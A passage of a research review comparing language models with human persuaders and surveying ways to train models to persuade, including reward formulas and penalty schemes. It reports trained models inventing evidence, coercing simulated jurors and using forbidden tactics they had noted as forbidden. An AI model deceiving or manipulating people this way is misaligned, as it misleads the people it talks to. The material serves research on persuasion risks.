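Most of the experiments described so far compared a model with a control group, or with the same model under different instructions. They show that models can change minds, but not whether models are unusually persuasive. To test that, researchers have to compare models with people, ideally people who are skilled, prepared and paid to win. Early comparisons found models and people about equally persuasive. In the most recent ones, which used newer models and typed conversations, the models were clearly more persuasive.

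### Early comparisons

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between models and people. It put the results on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the usual spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference. The average was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so neither was clearly ahead on average.

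The individual results varied a lot, and Hölbling and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of that variation to real differences between studies. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single message instead of a conversation. When the researchers analysed model, subject and format together, language models did better in conversations than in single messages. But they estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and warn that the analysis may have fitted noise.

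Two of the seven studies used live conversations with both models and humans as persuaders. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. GPT-4 with these details had 81% higher odds of increasing the person's agreement than a human opponent without them. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time. Without the details, GPT-4's odds were an estimated 22% higher than the human opponent's, a difference that could easily have been chance.

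The paper first reported that the personal details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. GPT-4 was still more persuasive than people, but the experiment cannot show that the details were the reason. The human debaters were also ordinary participants who earned nothing extra for winning.

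In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in a quiz. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Their partner, either a person or Claude, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. To give human persuaders a reason to try harder, the researchers paid them when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

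| Quiz takers who chose the persuader's answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid people |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Persuader arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Persuader arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so some quiz takers would have chosen the persuader's answer anyway. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders raised or lowered it by 7.8 points.

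Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly one point per question, mainly because quiz takers stopped accepting the wrong answers Claude argued for. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders in the first, although it was better at misleading quiz takers.

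### Newer models and campaign adverts

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven newer models with political adverts. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for immigrants without legal status.

On college fees, a short video of a human advocate raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four models raised it by an average of 20.3. On the minimum wage, the models moved people by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because the video failed to play, so the researchers estimated its effect by adjusting a result from an earlier study. That study, by the same three researchers and others, had found no clear difference between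 adverts and an older Claude model.

Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and Grok 4 was generally the least. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinions by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

The comparison with adverts partly reflects the difference between a conversation and a video. A typical conversation in the first experiment had seven turns and 614 words from the model, about four times as many words as a speaker can fit into a minute of video. The models could also answer objections, which a video cannot. It would be fairer to compare the models with people typing to the same participants.

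### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Earlier tests had found that models performed about as well as experienced persuaders. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025) reports that GPT-4's political messages rivalled those of experts and were more persuasive on some issues. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates. Independent raters gave it 51.2% of the wins, and it ranked sixth of 21 by average score.

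Such ratings do not show whether anyone changed their mind, and they can depend on the standard the judges use. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged debates between 13 computer science students and nine versions of three models. People who compared excerpts ranked all nine versions above every student. But when an automated system chose winners by formal rules of argument, the models ranked much lower. Under those rules, a debate ended if someone conceded the opponent's opening claim or withdrew their own, so the students may have done better only because they were less willing to give in.

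In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured changes in opinion directly. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments in which human persuaders and models held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

The first three experiments covered ten UK policy proposals. Each participant rated one from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a model. The control group instead talked to a model about a neutral subject. The persuading models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them received the information prompt, which had changed opinions most in the earlier experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

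| Human persuaders | Preparation or experience | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | None required | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Won a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| World championship debaters | About 1.5 hours of practice with real participants | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 5.9 |

The expert persuaders could research the issues in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour. The experts changed people's opinions, with the canvassers moving them by 6.9 points compared with the control group, but the models moved people by nearly 13 points in the same experiment.

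Tournament winners and debaters did better than laypeople, but individuals within each group varied little, and no single human persuader was better than the models. Exceptional talkers may not be able to stand out much in fourteen minutes of typing.

In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the models led them by 6.0 points.

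### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment tested whether models could also get people to give away money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

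Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude increased them by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give something, by 6.0 percentage points, and those who gave donated more of their pound.

Participants also rated their partner on seven tactics for encouraging donations, such as planning when to give, building up from small commitments and imagining regret. They rated Claude higher on all seven, although the researchers had asked it to use only one. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who feel persuaded may give their partner high marks for everything. The ratings are therefore poor evidence that Claude used all seven tactics.

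In the earlier petition experiments, information about an issue was among the weaker ways to get signatures. In the donation experiment, Claude's instructions were to give a different kind of information, about the effect of the participant's own gift. The experiment did not test Claude without those instructions, so it cannot show how much they helped.

### Coaching and a speed limit

In the second of the four experiments, the researchers tried to narrow the gap between the debaters and the models to find out why the models won. They gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the model that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the model would have written at key moments. They also created a slower version of the models that wrote messages about as long as a debater's.

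Slowing a model down is easy, since a program can delay its replies. Controlling the length is harder, because models follow word limits loosely. Each day, the researchers therefore calculated a new target:

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

- ℓ is the length to request next.
- E is the debaters' average, 51 words per message.
- M is the model's own average so far.
- p is the share of the planned conversations already completed.

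If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, the formula gives 45 words for the rest. That would bring its final average down to 51.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Gap to the unrestricted models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| Models with human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
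| Unrestricted models | 294 | under 1 | – |

The gap for uncoached debaters is 6.0 points here and 4.6 in the earlier table because this table compares each group only with the models in its own experiment. Coaching may have helped a little, but this is uncertain because the coached and uncoached debaters faced models in different experiments.

The slowed models and the coached debaters tied, each about four points behind the unrestricted models. Because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the unrestricted or slowed models, this is good evidence that length and speed cause much of the models' lead. It does not show which matters more, because the restriction changed both.

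The restriction also made participants feel less understood and enjoy the conversations less, by between six and seven points on 100-point scales. Their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell the most, by about 12 points each. However, they rated the slowed models as more human.

### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think length and speed matter because they let a model present more facts. They tested this with claim density, which is the total number of claims in a conversation, not a rate per word. Unrestricted models made about 37 claims and slowed models about 12.

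The slowed models wrote messages less than a fifth as long as before but made about a third as many claims. They therefore made more claims per word, assuming the conversations had about as many turns. If claims are what persuade people, the total number seems to matter more than the number per word.

The researchers then compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect in 13 conditions, such as each group of human persuaders and the slowed models. Conditions with more claims tended to be more persuasive, and a linear fit on the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The relationship was about equally close among human groups alone and among models alone.

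The analysis used the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling goes with roughly the same gain. An increase from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, accompanied a gain of 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. By this estimate, ten extra claims go with a much larger gain for someone who has made five than for someone who has made 50.

The R² of 0.89 needs caution because it comes from only 13 points, each an average over 179 to 1,717 fact-checked conversations. Averaging removes most of the differences between people, so the figure does not mean that claims explain 89% of the variation in whether individuals change their minds. The separate results for humans and models depend on even fewer points.

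Conditions with many claims also tended to have longer messages, faster replies and a model as the persuader, any of which could have contributed to the differences in persuasion. Claim density explained only 44% of the variation in the previous experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Adding human persuaders and slowed models probably widened the range of claim counts, which tends to raise R² by itself.

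Within single conversations, persuasion might also increase the number of claims, rather than more claims increasing persuasion. Participants could stop after their second turn, and someone who found the argument interesting would probably stay longer and so read more claims.

When Hackenburg and colleagues analysed claims and words together, claims were more closely related to persuasion. They also compared people with models after accounting for the number of claims. People were 0.9 points less persuasive than models when the slowed models were excluded, and 1.4 points more persuasive when they were included. Neither difference was statistically significant, so claim density could account for most of the models' lead.

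It is still unclear why more claims would help. Each one might be slightly persuasive, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that matters to a particular reader. People may also take many arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. The researchers' data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Whether claims were true seems to have made little difference to persuasion. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, with an R² of 0.75. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the number of false claims.

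### Results that do not fit

Some of the other comparisons are hard to explain by volume alone. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate. It wrote less than its human opponents but was at least as persuasive. GPT-4 relied heavily on logic and facts, so it may have made more claims in fewer words, but nobody counted the claims.

In the quiz experiments, DeepSeek wrote about 51 words per question and the human persuaders about 14, yet DeepSeek was hardly more persuasive overall. Adding many facts may help less when persuading someone about a trivia question than about a government policy.

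Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation for Claude's lead in the quiz. Claude used more words that express complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and persuaders who used more of these words were more successful. The words still accounted for a small part of Claude's advantage after the researchers controlled for how much it wrote. But they caution that they only counted the words, and some other feature of Claude's writing that accompanied them may have made it more persuasive. The explanation also doesn't hold for the political conversations, where models used fewer such words than people and were still more persuasive.

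Chen, Kalla and Le's results are a more direct challenge. They tested every model with the same information prompt and with a plain prompt, randomly assigning participants to one of the two. Overall, the information prompt did not make the models more persuasive. In the second experiment, it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. A model also rated 4,790 of the conversations. In these ratings, prominent use of sources, evidence and numbers had no significant relationship with changes in opinion, while suggesting an action, such as phoning a state representative, had the strongest relationship.

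These results may conflict less than they seem to. Rating how prominent the evidence is differs from counting claims, because a conversation can contain dozens of factual statements without naming a source. A model may also suggest phoning a representative only after the other person has started to agree. Still, the results make it risky to assume that asking any model for more facts will make it more persuasive.

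Volume is therefore the best available explanation for the models' lead in political conversations, but it does not hold in every setting. The volume is also partly a result of the study design, because Hackenburg and colleagues told every model in those conversations to rely on information.

### No sign of a new tactic

Supplying many facts quickly is a documented tactic. A well-read person with enough time could write the same messages, and a team with prepared notes might write them nearly as fast as a model. The models' lead over experts is therefore evidence of unusual capacity, but not of an undocumented tactic.

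The results under the speed limit make a hidden tactic less likely. If the models had discovered a phrase or a way of framing an argument that worked on almost anyone, they should have stayed ahead of debaters even in messages of 55 words, but they only tied. The coaching results also make a hidden tactic less likely, because debaters could see what the model would have written and copy anything useful, yet they still trailed. However, debaters could have missed a subtle tactic, and the limit would have removed any tactic that needs long messages, along with the extra facts.

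The close match between claims and persuasion suggests that any additional tactic has a small effect, but it does not rule one out. In the analysis without the slowed models, the 95% interval includes an advantage of up to three points that claims do not explain. Counting claims also does not measure how a model chose them. A model might be unusually good at picking the facts that suit one reader, which would belong to the third level of novelty.

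Most researchers begin with a catalogue of tactics. Chen and colleagues came closest to an open search by having GPT-5 mini compare successful and less successful conversations and list possible reasons for the difference. These amounted to ten tactics, including personal questions, compromise, rapport, moral appeals and calls to action. All ten are familiar, but this is weak evidence against the existence of new tactics, because a language model asked to describe a conversation will probably use existing categories.

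### Strangers typing for money

The experiments tested experts in conditions that suited models. Canvassers usually talk to people face to face, and debaters are used to speaking, but here both had to type to strangers. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. Both rules slowed people down, and speed turned out to matter.

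Models might lose some of their lead in speech, because no speaker can deliver 294 words in under a second and human rapport might count for more. But the evidence for this is limited. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and an experiment in which sympathetic listening over video did not add to persuasion.

The participants whom the models and humans tried to persuade were paid volunteers, and many took part several times. The models outperformed the human persuaders in participants' first sessions and in 45 of 49 subgroups. But people who would refuse a 14-minute political conversation with a stranger may react differently. A friend or family doctor can also draw on trust that a canvasser or model lacks with a stranger. The experiments did not test salespeople, negotiators or politicians as persuaders.

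### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. 2,782 people from the three political experiments rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The models' remaining effect was small but statistically significant, while the human persuaders' was too small to distinguish from zero. The models' lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants gave.

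The change in opinion faded much more than in the earlier experiments, where more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Much of the change researchers measure straight after a conversation evidently does not last. Even so, a lasting shift of 1.9 points from one short conversation could matter in a close vote if a campaign reached enough people.

The follow-up is also some evidence that participants had not just given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since doing so should not affect their ratings ten months later. But it tested the effect of very few conversations. People who use a chatbot every day might hear the same case many times, and none of these experiments measured whether repetition would make the effect last.

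## Training a model to be more persuasive

The models that beat debaters and canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were general assistants following a prompt. Developers can also train a model specifically to persuade, which is the most likely way for a model to learn a tactic that nobody has written down. A prompted model relies on what it has already learned, mostly from people's writing, but rewarding a model for changing minds can reinforce a message unlike anything in that writing.

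This kind of training starts from messages the model already writes. A new tactic has to appear in one of its attempts, perhaps by accident, before a reward can reinforce it.

### Three training methods

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of persuasive writing and train the model to predict them word by word. The penalty is the same as in the first stage of training:

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

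Here x is the request, yₜ is the next token of the example answer, and π is the probability the model gives that token given everything before it. The model learns to imitate the examples, so if they contain only documented tactics, training does little to teach it others.

Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same request, one of which worked better. One version, called IPO, has this penalty:

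(log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − log [π(l) / π₀(l)] − 1/(2τ))²

- w is the winning answer and l is the losing one.
- π is the probability the model gives an answer now, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage.
- τ is a number the developers choose. A smaller τ pushes the two answers further apart.

The penalty reaches zero when the winner's probability has risen by a set amount relative to the loser's. With τ at 0.5, that amount is 1 on the logarithmic scale, so the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is about 2.7 times what it was before. The model learns which of two texts to favour, so its training still depends on texts that already exist.

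In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own messages and receives a reward for the result. The simplest reward for persuasion is:

r = μ_T − μ₀

μ₀ is the listener's belief before the conversation, as a probability between 0 and 1, and μ_T is the belief after the last message. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average reward as high as possible. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same case. If the listener's belief rises by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, the average is 0.3, so the program makes the messages in the fourth attempt more probable and those in the other three less so.

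The reward does not depend on whether the messages are true, fair or similar to human writing. Developers usually add a small penalty for moving too far from the original model, which keeps the text readable and probably makes radically new tactics less likely.

### Fine-tuning tested on readers

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested the first two methods on 835 Americans. They started with a small Llama 3.1 model that other developers had altered to refuse less. It still refused to write more persuasively, so they first trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, which made it compliant. Next, they fine-tuned it on arguments from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Finally, they applied IPO to pairs of arguments from the same dataset, where one argument had changed readers' views more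 than the other.

Each participant read texts from a single source on ten issues, such as whether the US should keep the penny. The models also received a profile of the reader.

| Source of the texts | Average change on the study's rating scale |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Model trained on conspiracy pages | 0.103 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
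| The same model, with preference optimization added | 0.185 |

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments made the model significantly more persuasive, by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization produced no detectable further gain, perhaps because its preference pairs came from arguments the model had already learned to imitate.

These results are tentative. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, which conflicts with most other experiments. A follow-up analysis that allows for readers' starting views puts GPT-4 0.127 ahead of the neutral text for a typical reader, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had also found the reverse pattern. In their work, training models to imitate successful conversations produced no reliable gain, but using a reward model made open models clearly more persuasive.

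### Choosing from a list

Some systems cannot invent a tactic, whatever their reward, because training only teaches them which item on a list to use next. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) describes one such system, which asks for donations to Save the Children. At each turn it picks one of 27 options, which include tactics such as a credibility appeal and ordinary moves such as saying thank you. It then searches the charity conversations that Wang and colleagues collected for a suitable sentence, and a language model writes a reply only if none fits well enough.

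With 27 options, there are more than 14 million possible sequences of five, so the system could find one that no fundraiser has used. That would be novelty of the third level, but the system cannot reach the fourth.

Its rewards are also a poor measure of persuasion. They come from programs that predict whether the listener will agree, how much they will give and whether they will change their mind. The agreement predictor explained only 1.5% of the variation in agreement, and the donation predictor explained 15.5% of the variation in donations. The listener in training was a language model too. In the paper's sample conversation, the listener's lines include a question that should come from the fundraiser, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?"

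Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a list of tactics less rigidly in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*. They had models argue for false claims, such as that Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich, using one of 11 tactics or none. Preference optimization on the successful and failed messages then taught the models to choose tactics without instructions. The trained models are not restricted to the list, but most of their training messages used a tactic from it, so they had few examples of other tactics to learn from.

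### The prosecutor and the judge

A persuader can also change minds by controlling what information the listener receives. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this in their 2011 theory of Bayesian persuasion. The listener in the theory follows Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability after new evidence. In their best-known example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and a judge wants to reach the correct verdict.

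Suppose that 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%. If she learns nothing about individual cases, she acquits everyone. If an investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts only the guilty 30%.

The prosecutor can do better by openly committing to a less exact investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it reports guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A defendant reported guilty therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, half of them innocent.

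The judge knows how the investigation works and reasons correctly, so her beliefs are right on average. In 60% of cases she thinks guilt is 50% likely, and in the rest she knows the defendant is innocent, which averages to the original 30%. At least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, so the prosecutor can get at most 60 convictions when 30 defendants are guilty.

Selective disclosure is an old tactic, but the best way to use it in a complicated case can be hard to calculate. A trained model might find a scheme that no person has worked out, though the scheme would still be a new use of a documented tactic.

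Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used the theory to design a training environment. The persuader, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, argued for claims from four collections of debates and arguments. The listener, a larger Llama model, then chose one of seven positions from strong opposition to strong support. The persuader's reward was the score of the listener's position minus the score expected without any message. Unlike the prosecutor in the theory, the persuader did not announce, before learning the facts, a rule for what it would reveal.

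| Listener | Gain before training (points, three rounds) | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |

The figures after training are for PPO, one of two reinforcement learning methods that Cheng and You tried. Training improved results with all three listeners, but switching the listener from Llama to Mistral made a much bigger difference. The trained model's messages tended to include more information and express confidence more carefully, both familiar ways to persuade.

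### Invented evidence at the Old Bailey

Wei and colleagues also trained models to act as prosecutors, using records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters received a fixed list of evidence and presented three arguments in their own words. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported a probability of guilt after each argument. The juror started at 50% in runs where it was neutral and at 10% in runs where it was stubborn.

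The reward was the total change in the juror's probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. After 100 training steps, the smaller prosecutor raised the stubborn juror's probability by 86 percentage points, compared with 49 before training. The larger one also raised it by 86 points, compared with 37 before training. The largest possible rise was 90 points.

Another copy of the juror model checked the arguments for the 42 tactics in the expanded catalogue. Wei and colleagues class 11 of these as misaligned, meaning a model should not use them. Four distort the facts, and seven put improper pressure on the listener. The number of different misaligned tactics per trial rose by more than 25%. Against the stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

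False information, misrepresentation of real evidence and "belief coercion" (telling the juror what to conclude) increased the most. One trained model wrote, "I urge you to update your belief." It invented evidence in nearly every trial before the stubborn juror when it had trained against that juror, and in 73% of trials when it had trained against the neutral one. The models also invented more facts when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, although they had not trained on either task.

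In one theft case, from a trial held no later than 1913, a trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub. A human juror would probably have noticed the anachronism. But the simulated juror had been told in its prompt that, although the prosecutor might hide some evidence, whatever it revealed "is always true". Inventing evidence therefore exploited the rules of the game, and its success is a poor guide to how well the same lie would work on people. Belief coercion may have worked for a similar reason, since the juror had to answer with a number and the prosecutor could suggest one.

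Honest tactics could also work. Across 8,800 conversations, logical appeals were associated with larger changes in belief. The reward was the same for honest and dishonest tactics, so training could reinforce whichever the model found first.

Some of the invented claims may not have been deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether these claims were true, versions from later in training were worse at recognising that they were false. The models also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately.

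None of these persuasion tactics are new, since prosecutors invented evidence long before language models existed. But the checking model looked only for the 42 listed tactics, so it could not have identified an undocumented one.

### Penalties for misaligned tactics

Wei and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the reward:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ − 0.3 × (number of different misaligned tactics)

This leaves out the small bonus for format. Each misaligned tactic now lowered the reward by as much as a rise of 30 percentage points in the juror's belief increased it. Three of them would cancel out even the largest possible gain with the stubborn juror.

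After 200 steps, the penalty had cut the number of misaligned tactics by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger. It reduced coercion more than distortion. Persuasion still improved, but by only 27.3% and 26.0%, compared with about 76% and 132% without the penalty and with a simpler prompt.

The best compromise was to first train the models on examples by GPT-5.4-mini that contained no misaligned tactics, then apply the penalty. Misaligned tactics fell by 72.1% and 60.5%, while persuasion improved by 31.0% and 48.5%.

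Other measures worked less well. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, and so did the clean examples, but both effects faded when the reward had no penalty. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden and then used it anyway. Models trained to detect invented evidence did so almost perfectly, but they used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

The effect of a penalty also depends on which tactics it covers. Wei and colleagues' 31 permitted tactics include time pressure, appeals to guilt and subtle cues that work without the listener noticing, some of which other researchers would call manipulation. A model that loses reward for using any of the 11 penalized tactics has an incentive to find other effective ones. These could include honest argument, but also manipulation that the list does not cover. The experiment did not test for such manipulation.

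### Rewards during the conversation

A reward given only at the end of a conversation does not show which message worked. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore measured a simulated listener's attitude after every turn. The listener had a hidden reason to resist, such as a threat to its identity or a dislike of pressure.

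After each reply, the training program made a temporary copy of the conversation and asked the listener three yes-or-no questions. They asked whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it felt more open to the proposal. For each question, the program subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes". The average of the three results, B, runs from −1 to 1, and the reward for turn t was:

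rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

If B rose from −0.8 to −0.2, for example, the persuader earned 0.3. At the end of the conversation, the persuader also received 3 points for acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for refusal. Another model adjusted this final score by up to 2 points for the quality of the persuasion.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained with both kinds of reward won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. The rate was 35.8% for the same model trained only on the final rewards, and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 with no special training. Doubling the weight on the rewards during the conversation lowered full acceptance to 30.0%. The listener's attitude improved just as much, but the persuader was worse at getting a decision. A reward for changing beliefs can therefore teach a model to make a listener receptive without getting the listener to act.

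The trained model asked an open question in about 80% of its first messages, then moved on to detailed plans and requests for a decision. Liu and colleagues describe this pattern as emergent, but every persuader's prompt included the instruction "Diagnose first", and doing so counted toward the quality score assigned by another model. The pattern resembles deep canvassing, which did worse than a basic prompt when Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried it on people. They studied political opinions, while Liu and colleagues used mostly practical decisions, so the results may not conflict. But success with a simulated listener is not enough to show that asking first works on people.

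### From simulated listeners to people

Most of these systems learned from language models playing the listeners, because models are cheap and available at any hour. The gains matter outside the simulation only if people respond roughly as the models do.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had earned a delta, which the original poster awards for changing their view, and the other had not. The models played the poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.178 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

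Some of the disagreement may come from the deltas, since a poster can overlook a good reply or forget to reward it. But the models' judgments matched one another much more than they matched people's, so the models seem to share a different standard. Both people and models favoured longer replies with links. People also favoured confident wording and replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post. Confident wording had no clear effect on the models' judgments, and the models favoured replies that stayed close to the post. They also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to credibility. A model trained on these judgments might therefore learn to avoid the new material that people find convincing.

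This also weakens a common defence of simulated training. Cheng and You argue that because their persuader did better with unfamiliar listener models, it had not just learned to exploit one listener model. Liu and colleagues' persuader likewise won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time without having trained against it. These results rule out a trick that works on only one model, but a persuader that exploits a weakness shared by many models would pass the same test.

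Models can also be persuaded too easily. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), three rounds of misleading persuasion cut GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of knowledge and reasoning questions from 55.9% to 27.3%. Current models may be more resistant. Ju and colleagues found that listener models that had accepted a false fact often stopped repeating it when the question was reworded. A person who really believed that Eugen Roth worked in Paris would not usually change their answer because of the phrasing.

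Better simulations may help. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had models imitate several mathematical descriptions of how people depart from Bayes' rule. One of these can be written, for a question with two possible answers, as:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

When α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose a juror thinks guilt is 10% likely (odds of 1 to 9), then hears evidence that is nine times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. Bayes' rule gives even odds, or 50%. A juror who gives evidence too little weight, with β at 0.5, treats the same evidence as only three times as likely if the defendant is guilty, and reaches 25%.

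In Cheng and colleagues' study, small persuader models trained against a mixture of jurors changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against Bayesian jurors, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. This is a reason to train against varied listeners, but GPT-5-mini is also a model, so the result does not show that the training carries over to people.

### No undocumented tactic yet

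None of these studies has shown an undocumented tactic that works on people. The systems that wrote most freely addressed only simulated listeners. The trained models tested on people, in experiments by Dalmiere and colleagues and by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, learned from existing arguments or chose among replies that a model could already write. Neither team searched the results for new tactics, which would be difficult to recognise anyway.

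That no discovery has been made is therefore weak evidence that reward training cannot produce one. A stronger test would reward a model directly for changing people's minds, and the number of conversations required could be manageable. Liu and colleagues' best persuader trained on 3,840 conversations, in 60 steps of 64. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations with people to train their reward model.

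Rewarding a model for persuading real people would be less convenient, however. A simulated listener can start the same conversation four times with no memory of the earlier attempts, which makes it easy to see which attempt was best. A person would remember them, so the training program would have to compare messages across different people, and it would need many more conversations to tell whether a message was good or the listener was easy to persuade. A company with millions of chatbot users could collect enough conversations, and could base the reward on purchases or subscriptions instead of stated beliefs.

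## Tests that separate reproduction from new ability

To find out whether a model trained on real conversations persuades people in a new way, researchers could label the tactics in its messages, search its training text for the same words, or compare it with a leaflet or a skilled person. They could also restrict the model or teach people to copy it. Each test can rule out some explanations for the model's success, but no single test can identify an undocumented tactic.

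### Labelling with a catalogue

Labelling a model's messages with a published list of tactics can show how often the model uses documented tactics in new wording. It cannot show that the model uses an undocumented tactic, because a detector trained on known tactics would give a new one the nearest existing label or no label at all.

In some studies, the labeller can only choose from a fixed list of tactics. When Cheng and You analysed their trained persuader, they asked a model to pick the three main tactics in the persuader's messages from a list of eight, which included scarcity, politeness and evidence. The model would have picked three of those eight even if the persuader had invented a new tactic.

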